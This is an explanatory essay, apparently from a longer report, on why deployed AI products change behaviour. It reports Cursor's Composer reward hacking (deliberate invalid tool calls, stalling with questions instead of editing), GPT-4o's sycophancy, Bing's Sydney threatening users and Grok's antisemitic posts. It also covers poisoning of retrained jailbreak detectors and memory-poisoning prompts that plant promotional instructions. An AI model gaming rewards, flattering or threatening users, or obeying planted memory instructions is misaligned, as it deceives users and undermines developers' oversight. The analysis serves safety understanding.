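Developers often put a separate detector in front of a chatbot to catch jailbreaks before the chatbot answers. The detector is also a model, but retraining it takes much less compute than retraining the chatbot. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector whose weights stayed frozen to one that was retrained every week.

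They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023. The ordinary requests came from real chats. For about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, the researchers simulated how use might have changed over time. They took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where people voted on which ones worked, then drew ten for each day, favouring those with many votes or a fast-rising count. These dates therefore show when jailbreaks became popular on one website, which may not be when people used them on a chatbot.

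The frozen detector, trained on the first month, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It would still have classified any prompt from February the same way, so the whole increase comes from the change in inputs, the second sum in our formula. Piet and colleagues think the detector missed more because people moved on to new jailbreaks as developers trained their chatbots to resist the old ones.

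Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary requests. The frozen one caught 95.8% at the same rate of false alarms. More surprisingly, nobody had to label data after the first month. Each week the detector classified the new messages, and the researchers trained the next version on those classifications as if they were correct. This worked as well as training on the true labels.

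It worked less well when the researchers labelled only one week of data at the start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector caught in that case, with false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary requests.

| How often the detector was retrained | With its own labels | With true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
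| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The detector did no better than one that was never updated when it trained on its own labels and went two months between updates. Its early mistakes went into the training data, and the attacks had changed more by each update.

Retraining also did little against completely new attacks. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that weren't in their data. Of the prompts that got a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second method, which requires no training, checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets harmful answers to other requests. It caught 51% and 79%, respectively, but was less accurate than the retrained detector on the main data.

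A detector that retrains on user traffic itself learns from users, so they could poison its training data. If the detector misses a jailbreak, it labels the jailbreak as an ordinary request, and the next version trains on that label. An attacker who sends the same jailbreak thousands of times might make the detector increasingly confident that the jailbreak is harmless. *Rapid Poison* demonstrated the opposite attack, in which a small share of poisoned data made a quickly retrained detector block harmless queries.

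Piet and colleagues didn't test for this because they assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. They report that training the detector on its own labels didn't corrupt it, and they attribute this to how slowly the jailbreaks changed. But a patient attacker could also make changes slowly, and Barreno and colleagues had warned that gradual manipulation is hard to tell from a legitimate trend.

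A company can therefore truthfully say that its chatbot's weights are frozen even though another part of the product learns from users every week. If the chatbot starts refusing harmless questions, the detector may be the cause.

### Worse results without an attacker

Ordinary users can also get much worse results from an unchanged model by explaining what they want a piece at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. They gave each model the same tasks both in a single message and in pieces spread over several messages. In the split version of an arithmetic problem about making snowballs, for example, the user opens with the question and then says, one message at a time, how fast the snowballs are made, how many are needed and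 how quickly they melt.

Scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received the task in pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, went from 97% to 68% on code and from 90% to 64% on arithmetic. Rewording the tasks can't explain much of the drop, because the models kept about 95% of their original scores when the researchers put the same pieces into one message as a list.

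Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times. The score for a good run (90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between a good run and a bad one (10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that could still solve the problem would often guess at missing details, answer too early and then keep its wrong answer after it received those details.

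Developers can reduce randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. For GPT-4o, setting it to zero cut the gap between good and bad runs from 18 points to 3 when the model got the whole task at once. When the task came in pieces, a gap of around 30 points remained, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. In practice, some randomness remains at zero, and one different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

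Repeating the user's earlier messages reversed only part of the drop. GPT-4o averaged 93% on four of the tasks with full instructions and 59% when the instructions were split across several messages. A final message that restated everything raised the average to 77%. The researchers advise users to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. A small translation test showed no clear drop, probably because a model can translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones.

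Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the lost performance to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, not to a loss of ability. They report that a method aimed at this mismatch recovered much of the lost performance. The small drop in the score for good runs fits their view fairly well. On either account, the weights stay the same and the results depend on how the user presents the task.

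In Laban and colleagues' experiment, another language model played the users and always supplied all the necessary facts by the end of the conversation. The researchers think real conversations would probably go worse. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such conversations better. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain for today's chatbots, but a test using only complete, single-message questions would not detect it, whether large or small.

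### Is it drift if only the inputs change?

Piet and colleagues call the change in jailbreaks "drift", although they assume that the right label for a given prompt never changes. By the definition given at the start, which covers any cause, the frozen detector drifted because it missed more jailbreaks in the autumn than in the spring. The chatbot's operator has the same problem whatever the cause, and will usually notice that the rate of missed jailbreaks is rising before anyone knows why.

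The argument against the word "drift" is that it suggests the detector changed. An engineer who hears that a detector has drifted may look for a bad update or try to restore an earlier copy. But with a frozen detector, that copy is the same file and will miss the same jailbreaks. "Drift" also suggests slow, aimless change, whereas a jailbreak can spread in an afternoon because people choose to share it.

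The broad definition seems more useful to me for naming what a developer observes, as long as we say what changed. "The detector's miss rate drifted because users switched to newer jailbreaks" is accurate, while "the detector drifted" doesn't give the cause. Even the broad definition doesn't cover everything in these experiments. In Jones and colleagues' forecasts, failures increase with the number of queries but the failure rate stays the same, so nothing drifts. Laban and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a task rather than two dates, so their result would become drift only if a product's users began to explain themselves in smaller pieces than before.

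## Products retrained on their users' conversations and ratings

Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic keep a model's weights frozen between releases but may use people's feedback to train the next version, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

Among products whose developers have published details, the delay between a user's action and the resulting change in the weights ranges from about ten months to about two hours.

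### BlenderBot 3: learning from a partly hostile public

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. Meta built it to study how a chatbot could improve by talking to people. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote in the title of their paper, *BlenderBot 3*, that it "continually learns", but explained in a footnote that they would train it in large batches and that it was "not updated online". They mentioned Tay as a warning about adversarial users and planned to filter out trolls with the methods that Ju and colleagues had tested. On the website, a classifier and a list of keywords checked the user's messages and the bot's replies. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

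The first users came through a small advertising campaign, and few of them were hostile. After journalists and social media users took notice, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook, or Meta and its chief executive. Meta had learned little from the trial about these later users. Microsoft's user studies before Tay may have had the same weakness.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call "relatively arbitrary". By that measure, 26% were adversarial. Paid reviewers judged 2.4% of the bot's replies in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the others.

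The overall rate was 1.1%. If twice as many of the replies had come from adversarial conversations, the rate would have been about 1.6% with the same bot.

The simplest way for Meta to use these conversations was to train the bot to imitate what people said to it, which is roughly how Tay is usually said to have learned. Xu and colleagues compared this with several ways of learning from the bot's own replies, using a smaller version of BlenderBot with 3 billion weights. Some of these methods used people's ratings to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Since users had rated only a few replies, the researchers also trained a second model to predict whether people would call a reply good, and used it to label the rest.

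| What the researchers added to the training data | Share of new replies the rating model called good | Overlap with replies written by experts (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from BlenderBot's users | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| Everything users typed | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the bot's replies, good and bad | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| The bot's replies, with users' own thumbs up or down | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| The bot's replies, labelled by the rating model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
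| The same, repeated for a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Imitating users made the bot worse on both measures. Xu and colleagues note that imitation can work when both sides of a conversation play similar parts, as in a role-playing game Meta had run. Imitation doesn't suit an assistant, because people give it instructions and don't want instructions back.

The rating model's scores overstate how good the last two methods are, because the same model chose which replies those versions learned from. The comparison with experts' replies is a better check, and it showed small gains. The rating model had learned from paid reviewers and existing safety data as well as from users, so the table doesn't show how much users' opinions alone would have improved the replies.

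The bot's replies got better but not safer. In the most hostile conversations, a safety classifier classified 64% of the small model's replies as safe before any of this training and 60% after the first round with the rating model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rating model gave weight to many qualities besides safety, and that some replies it approved may have been unsafe. They fixed the problem by adding training examples of when the bot should change the subject and when it shouldn't, after which more than 99% of its replies in the same kind of conversation were classified as safe.

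Meta's full-size update, BlenderBot 3x, followed in June 2023, ten months after the launch. For this version, the researchers discarded the positive examples from anyone who had produced unsafe messages. Reviewers called 94% of its replies good, up from 85%, though only in conversations that had been safe up to that point. A developer with months to filter its data can therefore get useful training data from the public even when about a quarter of the conversations are hostile. However, most of the hostile users were probably just being rude, so the result is weak evidence of how well filtering would work against a patient attacker who plans what the next version will learn.

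### GPT-4o in April 2025: ratings that favoured flattery

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It edited the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

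OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. It hasn't said how old the ratings behind this update were, but a user's thumbs up probably took weeks or months to affect the model's weights.

OpenAI gave two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published on 2 May, describes the training. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, but this update added a reward signal based on them. The update also included fresher data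 and changes to memory.

OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the developer raises their share to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the replies, their scores and users' tastes haven't changed.

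We don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial by itself. It wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new signal. Still, the explanation fits what happened at Meta, where a chatbot trained to earn hearts began saying goodbye too often.

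OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests of personality, general usefulness and abilities such as mathematics and coding generally showed good results. Its safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style.

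OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. These users seemed to like it. But the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used to train the update. If people enjoy flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts their ratings. OpenAI gave this result more weight than its testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

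In the usual account of Tay, trolls coordinated an attack on a bot that learned within hours, before its developer could check what it had learned. When the GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI described ordinary people rating replies and mentioned no attack. Its staff had also tested the new version and discussed whether to release it. Slower retraining gives a developer time to look for faults, but OpenAI had no test for the fault in this update.

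We can also be much more confident that GPT-4o itself changed than that Tay did. OpenAI had both versions of GPT-4o and could compare them, and it corrected the behaviour by restoring the old one. Nobody outside Microsoft has seen such a comparison for Tay.

OpenAI restored the old weights quickly, but this may not have undone all of the update's effects. Returning to an earlier model doesn't by itself delete memories that the product saved while the sycophantic model was running. OpenAI reported that in some cases a user's saved memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

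After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users seemed to like the model. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Cursor: new weights every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains on its users' behaviour far more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. Most other developers, he writes, release a new model every few months.

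Cursor trains the model with a reward for each decision. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer accepts is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of success. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The model had mostly learned when to stay out of the way.

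The short interval comes from the mathematics of the training method, known as policy gradient. The direction in which to change the weights is

average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model does, π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to doing that, and R is the reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that most increases what follows it. Actions that earned a high reward therefore become more likely. But the average has to cover actions chosen by the current model. Once Cursor updates the weights, its existing data describes a model that no longer exists, so it needs to release the new one to users and watch what they do.

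*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. Most of Composer's training happens outside this process. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training to improve the model's knowledge, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on problems built to resemble real use. The live updates then adjust the model to things that are hard to simulate, especially the person giving the instructions.

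Before each release, Cursor runs automatic tests on the new version to check for significant regressions. In a comparison on real users, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and the figures come from Cursor, which sells the product.

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing what its developers wanted. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid calls, so Composer could avoid a bad score on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call. Training made deliberate invalid calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

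The second case was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions can be useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask questions when an edit looked risky. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of replies with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

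Cursor also saw reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, during training on artificial tasks, so reward hacking doesn't require live users. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because people trying to get work done will notice. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less convincing for conversation, since many of the people who received GPT-4o's flattery seem to have enjoyed it. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want.

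Neither of Cursor's accounts discusses users who might try to corrupt the model. The large number of requests should protect it from any one person, at least on common kinds of code. But a five-hour interval allows four or five updates a day, and Barreno and colleagues showed that frequent retraining can make a learner easier to manipulate. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each version would learn from fewer people, so one careless or malicious employee could have more influence.

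The Tab model's weights are frozen between updates, although Cursor calls the method "online". Composer updates have to pass tests before release. Both methods are closer to very fast periodic retraining than to a bot that changes after every message, but a programmer who rejects a suggestion can still affect what other users see later the same day.

### Why general chatbots don't learn continuously

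No large developer is known to serve a general-purpose model whose weights update continuously as people use it. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, stated in early 2026 that no AI lab had released such a model, and cited Cursor's Tab as an example of a frequently updated model. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems don't update their weights while answering users. Companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, but they would have little reason to hide a continuously learning chatbot, since it would be a selling point.

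One technical obstacle is that a network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two partial remedies. Developers can mix old data with the new or train only an adapter, as in the service that Feng and colleagues studied. Google lets business customers adjust its Gemini models with adapters, which work for small changes but not for larger skills.

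Security is another obstacle. The commentator Goedecke cites Tay in arguing that AI labs don't want to risk users poisoning a continuously learning model. The experiments on votes and labels support this worry, whether or not Tay learned from its trolls. Goedecke also points out that a company whose model has spent six months learning its code may not be able to transfer that knowledge to a better model, because it is stored in the old model's weights.

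Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists what a team would need before routinely letting a model change itself, including protection against poisoning, tests for lost abilities and a way to undo changes. It predicts that continuous updating will first take hold in heavily used products with clear feedback. Code completion fits that description, since the user either accepts a suggestion or doesn't.

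Other companies now sell this kind of retraining as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, raised $45 million for a platform that collects feedback on how an open model performs at a customer's work and automatically retrains the model on it. Its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, and Harvey uses the platform to teach models to analyse contracts. The founders say people stay in control of the training. These are specialised models for particular businesses, so a bad update would reach far fewer people than one to ChatGPT.

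Research has gone further than products. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, November 2026) covered an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model worked from practice problems, not users' messages, and each session started from the original weights. Nobody was known to have replicated the result, and the researchers wanted a person to approve every model made this way.

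Developers are fairly open about using consumers' data to train later versions. ChatGPT users can turn this off in their settings. Meta asked BlenderBot's users to agree to its terms and let them withhold any conversation by unticking a box. Cursor says it turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) from user interactions into rewards.

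## Products that changed behaviour without new weights

Some AI products have changed behaviour abruptly even though, according to their developers, the weights stayed the same. The change was in the standing instructions, the text the product put into the context, a user's saved memory, or the software that runs the model.

### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply.

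Grok's standing instructions had already caused trouble twice in the first half of 2025. In February users noticed a new line in the instructions, which xAI let the public read, telling Grok to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked about it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not say who was responsible, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

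On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained the incident later that week in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code upstream of the bot, and the update added instructions that the company had stopped using. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Others told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot that afternoon, 16 hours after the update.

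xAI traced the behaviour to particular lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the behaviour goes away. It singled out the three lines about offending people, matching the tone and being engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its usual values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

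This can happen without any learning. Suppose a thread contains ten antisemitic posts and someone tags Grok. Under its usual instructions, the model might object to the posts. If it is instructed to match their tone, it is more likely to write another antisemitic post. That reply joins the thread and may be part of the context the next time someone tags Grok there. Grok's replies in an unrelated thread, such as one about football, may not change.

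Standing instructions are stored state, so under the earlier formula this edit counts as a change in the system, even though the weights are the same. But the damage also depended on users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok is abusive only in hostile threads, in one reply in 10,000 under the usual instructions and one in five under the old ones. If hostile threads supply 1% of requests, the edit raises the overall rate of abusive replies from one in a million to one in 500. If people then rush to provoke the bot and hostile threads reach 10% of requests, the rate rises to one in 50. Under the usual instructions, the same rush would raise it only to one in 100,000. xAI gave increased abusive use as its reason for disabling the bot.

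The fault could affect anyone who tagged @grok or read its replies. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, and users reported at the time that Grok's private chat behaved normally. If the private chat ran on the same weights, its normal behaviour is good evidence that the weights alone didn't cause the abuse. It doesn't show that the three lines were the cause, because the private chat had different instructions and didn't read other people's threads.

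xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and tested it on simulations of the threads that had set off the abuse. It also published the new standing instructions and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

The ablations, if xAI ran them properly, show that the abuse depended on those lines. They don't show that the same lines would have had this effect on another company's model, or on Grok a month earlier. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that the published instructions also changed that weekend, with a new line about being politically incorrect. Some commentators doubted that a few sentences about tone could make ChatGPT or Claude write such posts, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. During the incident, a message on Grok's account said that xAI could "update the model where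 training could be improved", which is hard to reconcile with a fault unrelated to training. Both explanations may be partly right, since new training could have made the model more likely to produce abuse when given the old instructions.

### Grok and Tay compared

In both incidents, a chatbot posted Nazi material on the same social network, and its developer took it offline after about 16 hours. Leftover commands or instructions may have caused both, since Thomas guessed that Microsoft's engineers had forgotten to remove Tay's echo command. But Tay's command copied a user's sentence word for word, while Grok's instructions led a model to write new sentences in the style of the thread, which made Grok's posts much harder to recognise as echoes.

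The best evidence that Tay learned from its users is weak: it sometimes gave offensive replies nobody had dictated. Grok also posted Nazi references without being prompted in some cases, according to Engadget, and xAI says Grok hadn't learned from anyone. The comparison doesn't show how Tay worked, because Tay was built on older technology and there is no sign that it read whole threads.

Readers also can't easily tell from a screenshot whether a reply was unprompted. Posts to Grok can contain text that the model reads but people can't see, and a screenshot of one reply may leave out the posts above it. Ottenheimer had made a similar complaint about screenshots of Tay's replies nine years earlier.

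Musk first blamed the product, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Microsoft had put more of the blame on users when it described a coordinated attack on Tay. Either explanation could apply to a bot that repeats the ideas it receives.

### Bots that read about themselves

Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chat mode in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The chat mode ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and people soon knew it by its internal code name, Sydney. Within days users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In the most famous one, which lasted two hours, it told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his wife.

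Microsoft explained that long sessions could "confuse" the model and lead it to answer in a tone the company hadn't intended. This is plausible, because the bot's own earlier replies were part of its context, and after an hour of melodramatic conversation the most likely continuation was more of the same. The effect ended with the conversation, whether or not we call it a temporary change to the weights.

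Bing could also search the web, which let one person's words reach other conversations. On 9 February a user, Marvin von Hagen, posted the bot's secret instructions on Twitter. Five days later he asked the bot what it thought of him. It searched for his name, found the tweet and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The bot had no memory of him, but his tweet was public, so a stranger who asked about von Hagen might have received a similar answer. The web was in effect a memory shared by all of Bing's users, and Microsoft couldn't delete what other people had posted there.

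In November 2022, someone complained on Microsoft's support forum about a test version of Sydney, quoting replies that called the user delusional and powerless. If the exchange is genuine, the bot was already prone to hostility months before the public or the press encountered it, so news coverage can't have been the original cause.

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and made the bot end a chat if anyone asked about its feelings. It later raised the limit to 30. In the formula, the limit set D(x) to zero for long conversations and left r(x) unchanged. A year later, people were still finding prompts that produced similar rants from the same product, by then renamed Copilot. It is unclear from Microsoft's explanation whether the company also updated the model in February 2023, so the evidence that the weights stayed the same is weaker here than for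 Grok.

Grok itself had a similar problem the week after its shutdown, by which time xAI had released a new model, Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts. The earlier model's behaviour thus affected Grok 4 through public posts, and no training on them was needed. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this and of a related fault, in which Grok answered "What do you think?" by looking up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the instructions to mitigate both.

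Such posts can also end up in training data. In August 2024 a user showed that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could imitate Sydney and rant about Roose. The model presumably learned this from the many articles and transcripts online.

### Recommendations planted in saved memory

Anyone who gets a sentence into an assistant's saved memory can influence its replies weeks later, in conversations they never see. Microsoft (2026) found that ordinary companies had started trying this as marketing.

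Some companies have used website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the expected request for a summary, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it will later treat it like a preference the user had expressed. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant which cloud provider to choose. The assistant strongly recommends the company from the blog.

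Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to save whole paragraphs of advertising copy. The researchers traced the trend to free tools that add the buttons to a website. The tools' makers promote them as a way to get cited by AI.

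These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note, and it says that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Microsoft sells both an assistant and software that detects these links, so it has some reason to stress both the threat and its own protections.

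Each success changes the assistant for one person, but a company can put the same button in front of thousands of readers and slightly bias many assistants without changing the underlying model. A developer who tests the product from a new account won't notice, because a new account has no notes. Affected users may not notice either, since a recommendation for a plausible company looks like any other. They can remove the effect by deleting the note, if they think to look for it.

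Microsoft classifies the technique as memory poisoning, a category in MITRE's catalogue. The label fits these attacks better than it fits Tay, because a successful attack leaves text that the product will use again.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

A product's behaviour can also change without planted text or a hostile user. In August 2025 people began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate late that month and found three separate faults in its servers, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

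| Fault | When | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for very long contexts | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Servers sometimes gave a high probability to text that didn't fit, such as Thai characters in an English reply | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
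| Missing words | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes missed the top one | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The missing-words fault shows how a model's output can get worse after the weights have produced their probabilities. Suppose the weights give "right" a probability of 60%, "around" 30% and "back" 10%. If the software drops "right" before choosing, it will choose "around" 75% of the time and "back" 25%. A workaround had been hiding this fault since December 2024. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

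Misrouting affected a small share of requests, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have had about a 30% chance of this if each message had been routed independently. But later messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some people were badly affected and others noticed nothing. The rate rose sharply on 29 August after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers.

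Anthropic's tests had missed these faults. The company blamed noisy evaluations and noted that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong word may not spoil the final answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users' reports helped the engineers isolate the faults, and they confirmed what they could by reproducing errors and reversing recent changes. They could not reproduce the missing-words fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

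### Replies that depend on how busy the server is

An unchanged model can also give different replies when nothing is broken, even at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most probable next word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to how servers group requests.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can matter. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles several people's requests together as a batch, and for speed its software adds numbers in a different order for small batches than for large ones. The number of other people using the service can therefore very slightly change the probabilities the model gives to each word.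 This usually makes no difference, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply depends on that word.

Thinking Machines asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the researchers made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the reproducible version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

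The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, agree about the main cause in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that responses also changed with the number and version of the processors, especially in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

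So other users can change the answer someone gets, even though the model learns nothing from them and none of their text enters that person's conversation. The effect is mostly noise and doesn't necessarily make replies worse on average, but it means that one odd reply is poor evidence of a new model, even at a temperature of zero.

### What "frozen weights" leaves out

Freezing a model's weights rules out one cause of change in a product's behaviour. Users of @grok, Copilot or Claude interact with a whole system of weights, instructions, code and memory, and a test before release covers only the combination in place at the time. xAI said it normally tests a new model by itself, then as part of the complete bot. The update of 7 July created a combination that behaved quite differently.

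Freezing the weights still has a practical advantage because these changes were easier to reverse than anything a model has learned. xAI could delete a few lines of text, and Anthropic could restore earlier code.

Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that the weights stayed the same. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and only its own records could prove that. Outsiders could have made a partial check, because Amazon and Google also serve Claude and two of the three faults didn't affect their platforms. If Claude had done worse on Anthropic's servers than on Amazon's, the servers would have been the probable cause.

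Grok's users had less information. Publishing the instructions worked in February, when people spotted a bad line and xAI removed it. It works less well if code elsewhere can add lines before the text reaches the model, as happened in July. xAI listed the added lines in its statement but gave no figures from its ablations, such as how often Grok was abusive with each line removed. People also had little time to repeat the ablations on the public bot, because xAI replaced the model with Grok 4 the day after the shutdown.

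## Finding the cause of a change, and how long a test result stays valid

When Grok turned abusive, xAI could remove lines from its instructions and see what happened. Most people who depend on a chatbot can't do that, but they can run a replay test, which means sending the system the same set of inputs on two dates and comparing the replies.

### How to run a replay test

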